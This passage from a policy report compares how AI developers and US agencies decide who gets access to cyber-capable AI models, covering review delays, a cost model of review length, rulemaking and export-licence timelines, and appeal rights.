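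Even the fall in the share is uncertain. Mosk calls it "suggestive rather than established", partly because only 13 firms had access. Exploited flaws are also rare. In the main window, attackers exploited 59 flaws in Glasswing firms' products within three months of disclosure, and 8 in Chinese firms' products. The first evidence of attacks on Chinese products comes a median of 175 days after publication, so a short window misses most of them. The fall relative to the Chinese firms was statistically significant over one month but not over three, while the fall relative to the firms outside China was significant over three months but not over one.

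For a vendor of this size, a month without access meant about 36 fewer flaws disclosed, more than one a day. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws, so the study doesn't show that each month of waiting causes additional attacks, although the data are too sparse to rule out a moderate change in either direction. The study also compares firms that had access with firms that didn't. Measuring the effect of a month's review would instead require comparing firms that got access in April with similar firms that got it in May.

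The harm from a delay could show up later. Before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and for most of those months they had no model as good as Mythos Preview. A flaw left in a delayed applicant's code becomes more dangerous once attackers can search that code with a comparable model. The members may also have found more flaws than they disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, whereas Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms.

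Vendors did not become slower at fixing the flaws that outsiders reported. Mosk's figures rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but they cover only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed. They also do not show whether users installed the fixes. A hospital that mostly runs other companies' software could not have published 36 fixes a month. For such an applicant, the harm from waiting depends on its suppliers' access as well as its own.

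Organisations outside the programme also got some indirect help. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Mosk attributes this to researchers moving to code where they did not have to compete with the model. The shift makes waiting somewhat less harmful for those other vendors, but it does not replace searching their own code with the model.

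### An illustrative model of delay and error

Reviewing an applicant for longer makes a wrong grant less likely, but it also makes legitimate defenders wait. A simple formula shows how the best length of review depends on the two costs. All the numbers below are invented. The expected loss per applicant after a review of t days is:

L(t) = p·d·t + (1−p)·e·exp(−t/k)·H

- p is the share of applicants who are legitimate.
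- d is what a legitimate applicant loses per day of waiting.
- e is the share of illegitimate applicants who would get access without any review.
- k is the number of days in which a review cuts the remaining wrong grants to about 37%, so a smaller k means a faster review.
- H is the harm from one wrong grant, in the same units as d.

The first term of the formula is the cost of delay, which grows steadily. The second is the expected harm from wrong grants, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A review is worth continuing until another day would add as much delay cost as it removes in expected harm, which happens at t = k·ln[(1−p)·e·H / (k·p·d)]. If the fraction inside the brackets is below 1, the best choice is to approve at once.

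Suppose that 95% of applicants are legitimate, that each of them loses one unit per day of delay, that half of the others would get through unreviewed, and that k is 5 days. If a wrong grant does 2,000 units of harm, approving everyone at once causes an average of 50 units of harm per applicant. Each day of review causes an average loss of 0.95 units per applicant through delay. Review initially prevents harm at a rate of 10 units per day, but by about the twelfth day this rate has fallen to 0.95, equal to the loss from delay.

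| Case | Best review time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| H = 2,000 | 11.8 days | 15.9 |
| H = 200 | 6 hours | 5.0 |
| H = 2,000, with provisional access (d = 0.3) | 17.8 days | 6.5 |
| H = 2,000, with a faster review (k = 2.5) | 7.6 days | 9.6 |
| H = 2,000, applicant under attack (d = 20) | None | 50 |

The exact length of the review matters less than avoiding extremes. With H at 2,000, a review of 8 or 16 days produces a loss less than 2 units above that of the best review. Any review longer than about 53 days is worse than approving everybody immediately, and a 90-day review produces a loss of 85.5. With H at 200, the best review lasts six hours but barely reduces the loss compared with immediate approval.

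Provisional access is limited or temporary access while the review continues. If it does no harm and cuts the daily loss from 1 to 0.3, the reviewer can take six days longer and the total loss still falls by more than half. But if every illegitimate applicant also got provisional access, the advantage would disappear once each could do about 190 units of harm with it, a little under a tenth of the harm from wrongly granting full access.

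An attacker can also claim to be under attack, so the last row doesn't justify approving everyone who makes that claim. If only half of those who made it were legitimate, the best review would take 11.5 days even with a daily loss of 20. A quick decision in an emergency therefore depends on already knowing who the applicant is.

The formula leaves out a good deal:

- A review can wrongly refuse a legitimate defender, who then loses much more than a few days.
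- The daily loss is not constant. It may be small early in the head start and rise sharply when attackers get a comparable model or someone publishes the flaw.
- Once such a model is free to download, a wrong grant does less additional harm, but a legitimate applicant also loses less by waiting because it can use the free model. The best review time could go either way.
- No review catches everyone. Some attackers will have stolen a real company's account, and the more of them no review can detect, the less a long review is worth.
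- Reviewers have limited time, so a thorough check of one applicant delays the next.
- An average treats a rare catastrophe like many small losses, and it ignores who suffers them.
- Notice, reasons and appeals also make decisions acceptable to those affected, which the formula counts only as delay.

Mosk's results help estimate only one of the inputs, d, and they measure it in flaws rather than in the harm those flaws would have done. Estimating e and k would require records of how many applicants a developer wrongly approved and how long its reviewers took to notice.

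## How long does consultation take, and what does it achieve?

US agencies usually take between one and several years to make a rule with public consultation, but the public comment period is only a short part of that. In one cyber case, people had 61 days to comment on a draft, and the rule came out more than six years later. Drafting, negotiation, clearance between agencies and waiting took up the rest of the time. The public has no part in export licensing, where the average US licence took 62 days in 2025.

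Setting the criteria for who may use a restricted AI model is similar to rulemaking, and deciding on one hospital's application for access is similar to licensing.

### How a US agency makes a rule

Most federal rules go through notice and comment: the agency publishes a draft, anyone may object, and the agency must respond when it issues the final rule. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three phases:

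1. Agency staff identify a problem, gather information and write a concept paper. Work on the rule officially begins once managers approve it.
2. Lawyers, economists and subject experts draft the rule and analyse its effects, for example on small businesses. If the rule is significant, the White House's regulatory review office, OIRA, examines the draft and coordinates comments from other agencies. The agency then publishes the proposal.
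3. The public comments. The agency changes the rule or explains why it hasn't, redoes any analysis that the changes affect, sends a significant rule back to OIRA and publishes the final version.

OIRA generally has 90 days for each review. The Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says* puts the typical length at 60 days, though some reviews last 120 or more. Agencies can skip the proposal in certain circumstances, as GAO explained in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012).

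For the 2009 study, GAO traced 16 rules from start to finish. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. A rule on human space flight took 11 months to reach the proposal and another 12 to become final. A rule on air tour safety took 21 months to reach the proposal and another 40 to become final.

The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months, which is lower than GAO's average. It reports just over a year at the agency that runs Medicare and an average of a decade for four workplace safety rules. The two figures differ partly because one is a median and the other a mean, and probably also because GAO included the work before the proposal.

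Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules took 4.4 years on average when the agency had also asked for comments before drafting a proposal, twice as long as rules without that step. But Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that agencies may add the early round when a rule is complicated or contentious, so the extra round may not be the cause of the delay.

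The same caution applies to blaming White House review for delays. Towns (2009), a congressman who used GAO's figures to argue for reform, noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission averaged about one year per rule, compared with five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. The Commission's rules don't go to OIRA, the White House office that conducts the reviews. But GAO looked at only four rules from each agency, and rules on company accounts differ from rules on drugs. OIRA's reviews also led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules it examined, including changes to the text of the rule itself in 5.

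GAO could not determine how much of the four years was work and how much was waiting, because the agencies had little data on how they spent their time. Two cyber rules allow a rough estimate.

### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among states to coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added controls related to intrusion software, which is roughly software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or run someone else's instructions. According to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, the controls covered systems, software and technology specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself.

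The Wassenaar list is not binding in US law, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, had to write a rule. It published a draft on 20 May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sums up the three main objections: the draft covered more than intended and described the tools inaccurately; it required licences for many legitimate security transactions; and its control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research.

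Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the wording was vague and too broad and would harm the companies and researchers who defend US networks. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), however, argued that the controls placed no restrictions on researching, developing or selling exploits. EFF, a US digital-rights group, blamed the American draft more than the agreement, because the British version of the same controls did not restrict vulnerability reporting.

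The dispute mattered because the finder of a flaw and the vendor are often in different countries. If a technical report on a flaw had counted as controlled technology, the finder might have needed a licence before sending it abroad. Even in 2023, when licences were issued faster than they are today, the average one took 38 days, whereas the React flaw went from first report to public fix in four days.

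The Washington Times (2015) reported that the Commerce Department promised to revise the draft nine days after comments closed. The US then went further and renegotiated the international text. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members published three changes:

- The controls on hardware and software now refer to "command and control", which ties them more closely to tools for malicious use.
- Technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident is exempt from the control on developing intrusion software.
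- Products that only provide basic software updates are exempt too.

These changes closely answer the objections, and the exemption for disclosure protects the exchange of information that gets flaws fixed. The bureau probably would not have arrived at them without hearing from people who report vulnerabilities. Putting the new text into a US rule still took nearly four more years.

| Stage | Period | Length |
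|---|---|---|
| Drafting the first US rule | December 2013 to May 2015 | 17 months |
| Public comment | May to July 2015 | 2 months |
| Reconsidering and renegotiating | July 2015 to December 2017 | 29 months |
| Producing the second US rule | December 2017 to October 2021 | 46 months |

The 29 months led to a better text. By then the states had settled the main dispute, but the bureau's history of the rule gives no reason for the 46 months that followed.

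The delay had a downside, but its size is unknown. The US accepted in 2013 that these tools needed controls because they could be used for espionage and surveillance, but its rule did not take effect until 7 March 2022. The bureau had no export data for the newly controlled tools. For related goods in existing categories, it counted 980 shipments in 2020, of which 120 would need a licence application under the new rule. An earlier rule might therefore have affected few exports, although a single sale can do a lot of damage.

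A second consultation was much quicker, though the hardest questions had been answered by then. The bureau published the complete rule on 21 October 2021, took comments for 45 days before the rule came into force, and received 12 comments. Commenters found the term "government end user" vague, so the bureau added a detailed list of who counts as one, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022). It refused to drop the duty to check whether a foreign researcher is acting for certain governments, because those governments could otherwise obtain the tools through such researchers. The revised rule came out seven months after the first version.

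### The incident-reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law on 15 March 2022. It requires CISA to write a rule making covered organisations in sectors such as energy and health report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. As of 10 November 2026, almost 56 months later, CISA had not issued a final rule.

Congress had allowed much of that time. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) that CISA had two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. The proposal appeared in April 2024, only a few weeks late. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less paperwork and a closer fit with other reporting rules.

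The schedule then slipped repeatedly. In August 2025, before the October deadline, Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported a new target of May 2026. CISA planned public meetings for March and early April 2026 to hear more views, but called them off because its parent department had run out of funding; Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reproduces the notice. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that the meetings took place in June, after a three-month delay that did not improve anyone's understanding of the rule.

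In July, CISA expected to finish its cyber incident reporting rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), but it didn't send the rule to the White House until 1 October. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the White House has cleared many final rules within a few weeks. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this one was still pending after 40 days.

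Nobody outside government can yet judge what the consultation achieved, because the revised text is secret. The national cyber director said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If so, the comments had some effect, and a company under attack may have fewer forms to fill in.

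For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Everyone else reports voluntarily, so CISA probably learns late, or not at all, of some attacks that it could warn other likely victims about. Prompt mandatory reports would also improve the exploitation dates in public catalogues, many of which record only the day a vulnerability was listed.

### Export licences

Each export licence decision covers one transaction and is made without public comment. BIS has nine days for an initial review of an application and may then refer it to other departments, which have 30 days to give a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes up to committees of more senior officials. BIS must decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, although the count pauses in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for information from the applicant.

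The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average processing time of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in 2025 and 60 days for 2024. The average for 2023 was 38 days. In a letter to the bureau, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) linked the slowdown to the Commerce Department's loss of about 20% of its staff. Nearly all of the increase came in 2024, before the present administration took office, so neither the staff loss nor the 43-day government shutdown at the end of 2025 can explain most of it.

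Firms describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by a Washington think tank, found that 56% of respondents reported average review times of more than 180 days and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. The survey covered only 31 firms, about two thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The US-China Business Council (2026) heard of applications pending for one to two years.

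Both sets of figures can be right. The official average covers applications that the bureau has processed, so it excludes a case that has waited a year without an answer. The surveys also lean towards sensitive exports to China. Still, exports to friendly countries slowed too. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry data showing that chip licences for allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025.

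Some of the extra time may go to real scrutiny, since the bureau says it has ended the "rubber-stamping" of applications. But during other delays, no one is learning more about the applicant. The firms in the CSIS survey described long waits before an officer took up their case, and said applications for China seemed to be stuck at final approval until the bureau's leaders settled their policy.

British export licensing offers a rough comparison. According to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), officials closed 53% of standard applications in the newer of two licensing systems within 20 working days in 2025, and 91% within 60. In the older system, they closed 72% within 60. The mix of cases may differ between the systems, and these figures don't give an average processing time, but a careful state can evidently decide many applications in four weeks.

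### Which parts can be shorter?

None of these procedures would have fitted comfortably into the head start that Project Glasswing gave its members. Even the quickest rule GAO reviewed took far longer than the 143 days between the project's launch and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. An export licence that took the average time to process would have used 62 of the 87 days available to organisations that joined in June.

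Waiting time is the easiest part to cut, since it does nothing to improve the review. More reviewers would help, and so would letting career staff decide low-risk cases, as CSIS recommends. Sorting applications by urgency helps the applicants whom delay would harm most. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety* (2026) describes a process at BIS that lets exporters ask for priority if national security or the safety of life and property urgently requires a licence. However, priority review won't save time if every exporter requests it.

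A legal deadline alone does little to prevent delays, as the 90-day limit shows, but publishing the waiting times would at least expose them. A bill before the U.S. Congress would require BIS to report average and median processing times and the number of applications on hold without action.

Clearance between agencies is harder to shorten safely, because the other agencies may know something the first one doesn't. The agencies can review a case at the same time instead of one after another, but they need the same file. A later GAO report recommended that the Commerce Department give the agencies reviewing licences all the relevant information, and the department agreed.

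Drafting can start before anyone applies. Showing the text to practitioners early also helps. If security researchers had checked the Wassenaar wording in 2013, the members might have avoided much of the 29 months they spent reconsidering and renegotiating it. A developer could likewise ask hospitals and open-source maintainers about its access criteria while it is still testing a model.

The comment period could be somewhat shorter, since the central objection surfaced quickly. By 12 June 2015, just over three weeks after the draft appeared, the outcry had led BIS to publish a clarification. But BIS defended the draft in it, and changed course only after hundreds of comments had arrived. Bratus, who wrote on the last day of the period, had read the clarification and explained why it did not solve the problem. A three-week consultation would have revealed the objection but left little time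 to test the bureau's answer. It would also have favoured organisations with lawyers and policy staff over a small hospital or a volunteer project.

If a consultation has to be shortened, reading and answering the comments should be the last step cut, because a decision-maker who collects objections and ignores them gains nothing from collecting them. This work takes days for 12 comments and longer for 300, but in the intrusion-software case it was a small part of the eight years.

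## How do the access programmes of 2026 decide?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide without consulting the public who may use their models for advanced security work. In early December 2026, Anthropic aimed to answer applications for ordinary defensive work within two days, while OpenAI gave no target. Both companies check who applicants are and what they do, but neither promises to give refused applicants reasons or an appeal.

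### What an approval changes

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Mythos is only for organisations and people that Anthropic has vetted. An access decision therefore mostly determines which requests the safeguards let through.

Users without approval can review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. The filters block them when they try to prove that an exploit works or carry out a penetration test, an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the general models as conservative and says that they block most cyber work.

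Almost all of an applicant's wait is for the decision, because a company can usually turn on access quickly after approval. At OpenAI, a settings change takes effect in 10 to 15 minutes. The main exception is Mythos bought through another company's cloud service, which becomes available about five business days after Anthropic approves the applicant.

### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since 6 October 2026. All three include the Mythos models, but the filters allow more at the higher levels. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as they stood on 2 December.

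| Level | Work it permits | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

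Defense Access requires little evidence. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and attest that they use multi-factor authentication and that they replace the keys their programs use to reach the model at least every seven days. Anthropic can process these applications quickly because it takes the applicant's word for the security controls.

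For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the kind of applicant. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
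- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months

A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must show that the company has a serious security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance. The team also needs certified staff, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic wants links to sources it can check independently, and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

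These lists are much more specific than anything Anthropic published about how it chose the first Glasswing members. An applicant can see what it lacks before applying. A start-up with no business track record can still qualify if it has found and reported a real vulnerability. But Anthropic warns that matching the list does not guarantee approval, so a firm that has every document can still be refused on unpublished grounds.

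Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they may test critical systems and list what they cannot do at the Red Team level. Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. It moved the existing Glasswing members to this level and stated in October that they needed no new approval for current models. Repeating the checks on companies that already had Mythos would have taken reviewers' time. Still, newcomers face a review with no time limit and must meet new published criteria that the earlier members never had to meet.

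Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, can now apply for Defense Access. Anthropic opened this route more than five weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3, the comparable Chinese model, were due for release, so the programme came too late to give these researchers a head start.

### Lower-level access during the review

If an applicant for Red Team or Specialized Access qualifies for a lower level, Anthropic grants that level while it reviews the rest of the application. This provisional access makes waiting considerably less harmful. For example, a power company waiting for approval to test its control systems can already use Mythos to analyse malware or check a reported flaw.

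The arrangement doesn't help with the task that led the company to apply for more access. Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real, but developing exploits and attack tools requires the Red Team level. A tester whose whole job is to attack systems therefore gains less from the arrangement than a hospital's security team does.

Anthropic also takes less risk than it would by giving every applicant some access. Applicants must first meet the lower level's requirements, and Anthropic by default keeps records of participants' activity to detect misuse. An impostor who passes the identity check gets at most the lower level until the fuller review ends.

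### Refusal and withdrawal

Anthropic emails the applicant its decision or a request for more information, but does not promise to explain a refusal. A refused applicant keeps access to the general models and any level that Anthropic did approve, and may reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence.

At the Defense level, an applicant refused on day 2 could apply again on day 9 and have an answer on day 11, if Anthropic met its targets. At the Red Team level, a refusal after two weeks, a week's wait and another two-week review add up to 35 days, about a quarter of Glasswing's 143-day head start. An applicant who doesn't know what was wrong with the first application may also spend those weeks correcting the wrong thing.

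In July, when Anthropic's programme had a single level, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said, "We expect to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". Declined applicants could submit a report or appeal form after checking for two common mistakes. The October and December versions of the rules have no appeals section.

Applying again is not a full substitute, because the same reviewer might handle the second application the same way. But it lets the applicant add new evidence, which may be all an honest firm with poor paperwork needs.

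People who fail the identity check, for example because of a blurred passport photo, have more and clearer ways to get help than a testing firm whose evidence Anthropic found too thin. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, they get several attempts and then a contact form, and anyone whose whole account Anthropic has suspended can use a separate appeal form.

Under the December rules, Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The October version named no grounds. The newer wording limits withdrawal to suspected violations, but Anthropic still decides whether one has happened and does not promise a warning or a hearing. Serving customers without permission is one of the listed grounds for removal.

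Access can also stop automatically. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console puts more people on the Red Team or Specialized level than the limit allows, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until the organisation is back within the limit. An administrator who adds one person too many during an emergency could therefore cut off the whole team. However, the console shows how many places are in use, and the organisation can fix the mistake itself.

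### How Anthropic's targets changed

| Date of the rules | Levels | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | One | Two business days |
| 24 October 2026 | Three | Seven business days for a decision or a request for more information |
| 2 December 2026 | Three | Two days, two weeks or none, depending on the level |

In July, the programme had a single level, which covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the programme would allow more dual-use work within weeks and add Mythos-class access later. The seven-day target came with that expansion.

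By December the target for approving basic defensive work was back to about what it had been in July, but testers faced a longer wait. In July they could get permission to exploit vulnerabilities and develop attack tools under the two-day target, but by December they needed Red Team Access for the same kind of work, and its approvals were taking longer than the intended two weeks. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the approval now also covers a stronger model, so a mistaken grant could do more harm.

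Setting a separate target for decision time at each level probably helps most applicants, because a hospital that only wants help with defence no longer has the same target as an exploit developer. But Anthropic's programme rules give only targets, with no figures for how long decisions took. Anthropic attributes the Red Team delays to high demand, which suggests that applications are waiting for a reviewer.

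### Security firms need a second approval

Many small organisations hire a firm to test their systems, and Anthropic tells them that the firm should apply. But an approval covers only the firm's own code and systems. To work for customers, the firm needs a separate approval for each service, which it can request only after joining the programme. Anthropic aims to handle these requests in about one week.

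Under the current targets, a penetration-testing firm would therefore wait at least three weeks before it could use Red Team Access for a hospital. The firm's staff must also run the model and review the results, because customers may not see its raw output. These rules reduce the risk that a customer misuses the model through the firm, but they also delay help for the organisations least able to apply themselves.

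### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* presented it as a way to reduce obstacles for defenders while preventing data theft, malware and unauthorised testing. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider set of security products. OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026 and added the levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

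Blue is for work such as incident response, malware analysis and testing fixes, and is open to individuals, companies and governments. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI notes that some may have it "as an exception", but does not publish how they got it.

An organisation approved for Red needs a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model that OpenAI introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

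Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 even at its lowest access level, whereas OpenAI's approvals depend on the model. Blue loosens the filters on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard filters unless the organisation has Red. A Blue member may therefore have access to a strong model but be unable to use it for the work it was approved to do.

An organisation goes through the following steps, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out:

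1. An administrator submits an application form.
2. Persona, an outside company that checks identities, emails the organisation's contact to verify the business.
3. OpenAI carries out its own checks on eligibility and suitability.
4. OpenAI tells the organisation which levels, models and products it may use.
5. The organisation's administrators turn on access for particular users or projects.

OpenAI gives no time target for any of the checks. Its help page says only that verification may be quick, but access depends on the broader review and account setup. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* warns that an incomplete or inaccurate form may delay applicants or prevent them from joining.

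OpenAI's criteria are also more general than Anthropic's. OpenAI weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the "broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor makes sense when places are limited, since a fix to widely used software protects many people. But it could count against a regional hospital, which mostly protects itself and its patients.

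The rules for individuals are more precise. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, turn on OpenAI's strictest account security and own an approved type of physical security key. Existing members had time to comply because OpenAI told them about the key in advance and later moved their deadline from 1 September to 1 October, but someone who first applies during an incident may have to buy a key before the identity check can begin.

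### Can a refused applicant try again?

In mid-2026 a member of OpenAI's support staff answered a complaint in the company's forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, saying that staff could not override or explain a failed verification and that the programme did not support retries or appeals. OpenAI's help page had almost the same wording on 20 August, so this was official policy.

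By 16 November OpenAI had relaxed the rule slightly. An applicant may now submit the verification again if the process offers another attempt. OpenAI still does not let its support staff override a decision or describe the checks behind it. It has removed the sentence ruling out appeals but has not added an appeal process. A version of the page from 28 November has the same rules.

The complaint came from a security researcher at a large company who was applying privately. By the researcher's account, they passed Persona's identity check, but OpenAI's page repeatedly showed messages that the applicant couldn't be verified or that the account was ineligible. The page also had a prompt to try again, so the researcher tried four or five times. A colleague on the same team got through after a few attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected that accidentally applying through the route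 for organisations had caused the problem.

OpenAI moved the case to a private support ticket, and the researcher later wrote that the fault remained. The researcher also reported that Anthropic had approved an application at once. This is one applicant's account, and people whose applications go smoothly have little reason to post about them, so we can't use it to estimate either company's error rate. That would require counts of applications, refusals and later corrections, which the programmes' public rules don't include.

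OpenAI has acknowledged one error. It corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts the fault had affected. It apologised and emailed those users, who had to apply again under the current requirements with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI does not say how many accounts were affected or what the fault was. Any legitimate defenders among those users lost access through OpenAI's mistake and had to go without it while they waited for a new decision.

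OpenAI explains other withdrawals more clearly. If a member's plan or security settings no longer qualify, OpenAI stops the member's access and then sends a notice identifying the requirement that changed. A member who lost access over security settings must correct them and verify their identity again to regain it.

A company that believes OpenAI has wrongly assessed its eligibility can also send a correction request to its OpenAI account team. An individual can contact only the support staff, who can help with technical faults but not with the decision.

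### Applying during an attack

Neither programme's rules include a faster route for an organisation already under attack. Anthropic's two-day target is short enough to be useful in many cases, but an organisation has to discover the attack before it can apply. The operator of the Japanese server described earlier learned of its intruders late on a Sunday. If the programme had existed then and the operator had applied on Monday, the target date would have been Wednesday, five days after the first break-in.

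The wait can also grow because an owner or administrator of the account has to apply, and that person may be asleep or busy with the incident. A hospital that buys Mythos through a cloud service would wait roughly nine days in all. It would get the other models sooner and could use the general ones from the start.

Even after approval, a defender may not know why the model has refused a request. OpenAI suggests that organisations test their access by asking for a working exploit of the React flaw from December 2025, to be run only on their own machines. If the model refuses, the cause may be a missing approval, a wrong setting, an old key or a limit that applies to everyone. A team that first runs this test during an attack could lose hours finding the cause.

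Most of these delays disappear if the defender applies and tests its access before it needs it.

### The programmes compared

"Undisclosed" in the table means that the company's published programme rules do not settle the point.

| | Anthropic, 2 December 2026 | OpenAI, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time target | Two days for Defense; two weeks for Red Team, then overrunning; none for Specialized | None |
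| Published criteria | Evidence lists, most detailed for Red Team | General factors, with detailed security rules for individuals |
| Reasons for a refusal | None promised | Support staff do not explain failed verifications; undisclosed for organisations |
| Appeal | None listed; a new application after seven days | None listed; another attempt if the process offers one |
| Provisional access | A lower level, if the applicant qualifies for it | Undisclosed |
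| Outside review | The US government takes part in Specialized decisions; otherwise undisclosed | Persona checks identities; review of refusals undisclosed |
| Reasons for a withdrawal | None promised | Notices identify a plan or security requirement that the member no longer meets |

It is reasonable to keep some reasons for rejection secret, because an impostor who learns which identity check failed can prepare better papers for the next attempt. This argument is much weaker for Anthropic's Red Team evidence, because the list is already public. Telling a firm that its accreditation had expired would not help an attacker, and would spare both sides a needless second review.

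The programmes probably don't save much time by leaving out reasons either. A reviewer who finds a document inadequate could write that down in a few minutes. The two-week target at the Red Team level, and the delays beyond it, come from the time applications spend in the queue and under review.

Of the outside participants in the table, Persona supplies information for OpenAI's decision, and the US government helps Anthropic make its decision. Neither arrangement protects applicants against mistakes, because neither gives a refused applicant an independent review. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body joining private and public organisations might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind, but it did not propose that this body hear appeals.

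### The US government's part

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the US government a role in these choices. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days and work with it to select "trusted partners". Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing the same day.

The 30 days don't delay other defenders if the government tests a model while selected defenders are already using it. If the government gets access first, the defenders lose up to a month, because the developers of competing open-weight models don't wait for the test to finish.

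With joint selection, the government may know something the developer doesn't, for example that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, or that an obscure supplier keeps a large part of the power grid running. But a refused organisation may not be able to tell whether the developer or the government turned it down, or whom to persuade. A voluntary arrangement between the two also gives third parties no right to notice, reasons or an appeal unless its terms provide for these.

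Even a government agency can wait months for access when there is no formal public procedure. CISA got Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after Anthropic announced it. By 1 June, 55 of the head start's 143 days had passed. Anthropic had good reasons to start with the large software vendors, but CISA spent those weeks advising the rest of the country on its defences without the model that the launch partners were already using.

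## How do CISA's emergency directives work?

CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency and part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), can order more than a hundred federal agencies to secure their systems within a day or two. By contrast, it waited about two months for access to Mythos Preview. CISA can issue these orders quickly because Congress settled years ago when it may do so and what an order must contain. But the orders cover only the government's own systems, so they are only a partial precedent for choosing which outside organisations may use a powerful model.

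### What the statute allows

Congress created the power to issue emergency directives in December 2015, in section 3553(h) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code. The power formally belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and CISA issues the directives on the Secretary's behalf.

CISA can issue an emergency directive in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that substantially threatens an agency's information security. It doesn't need proof of a break-in, but a minor flaw in an unimportant system wouldn't qualify.

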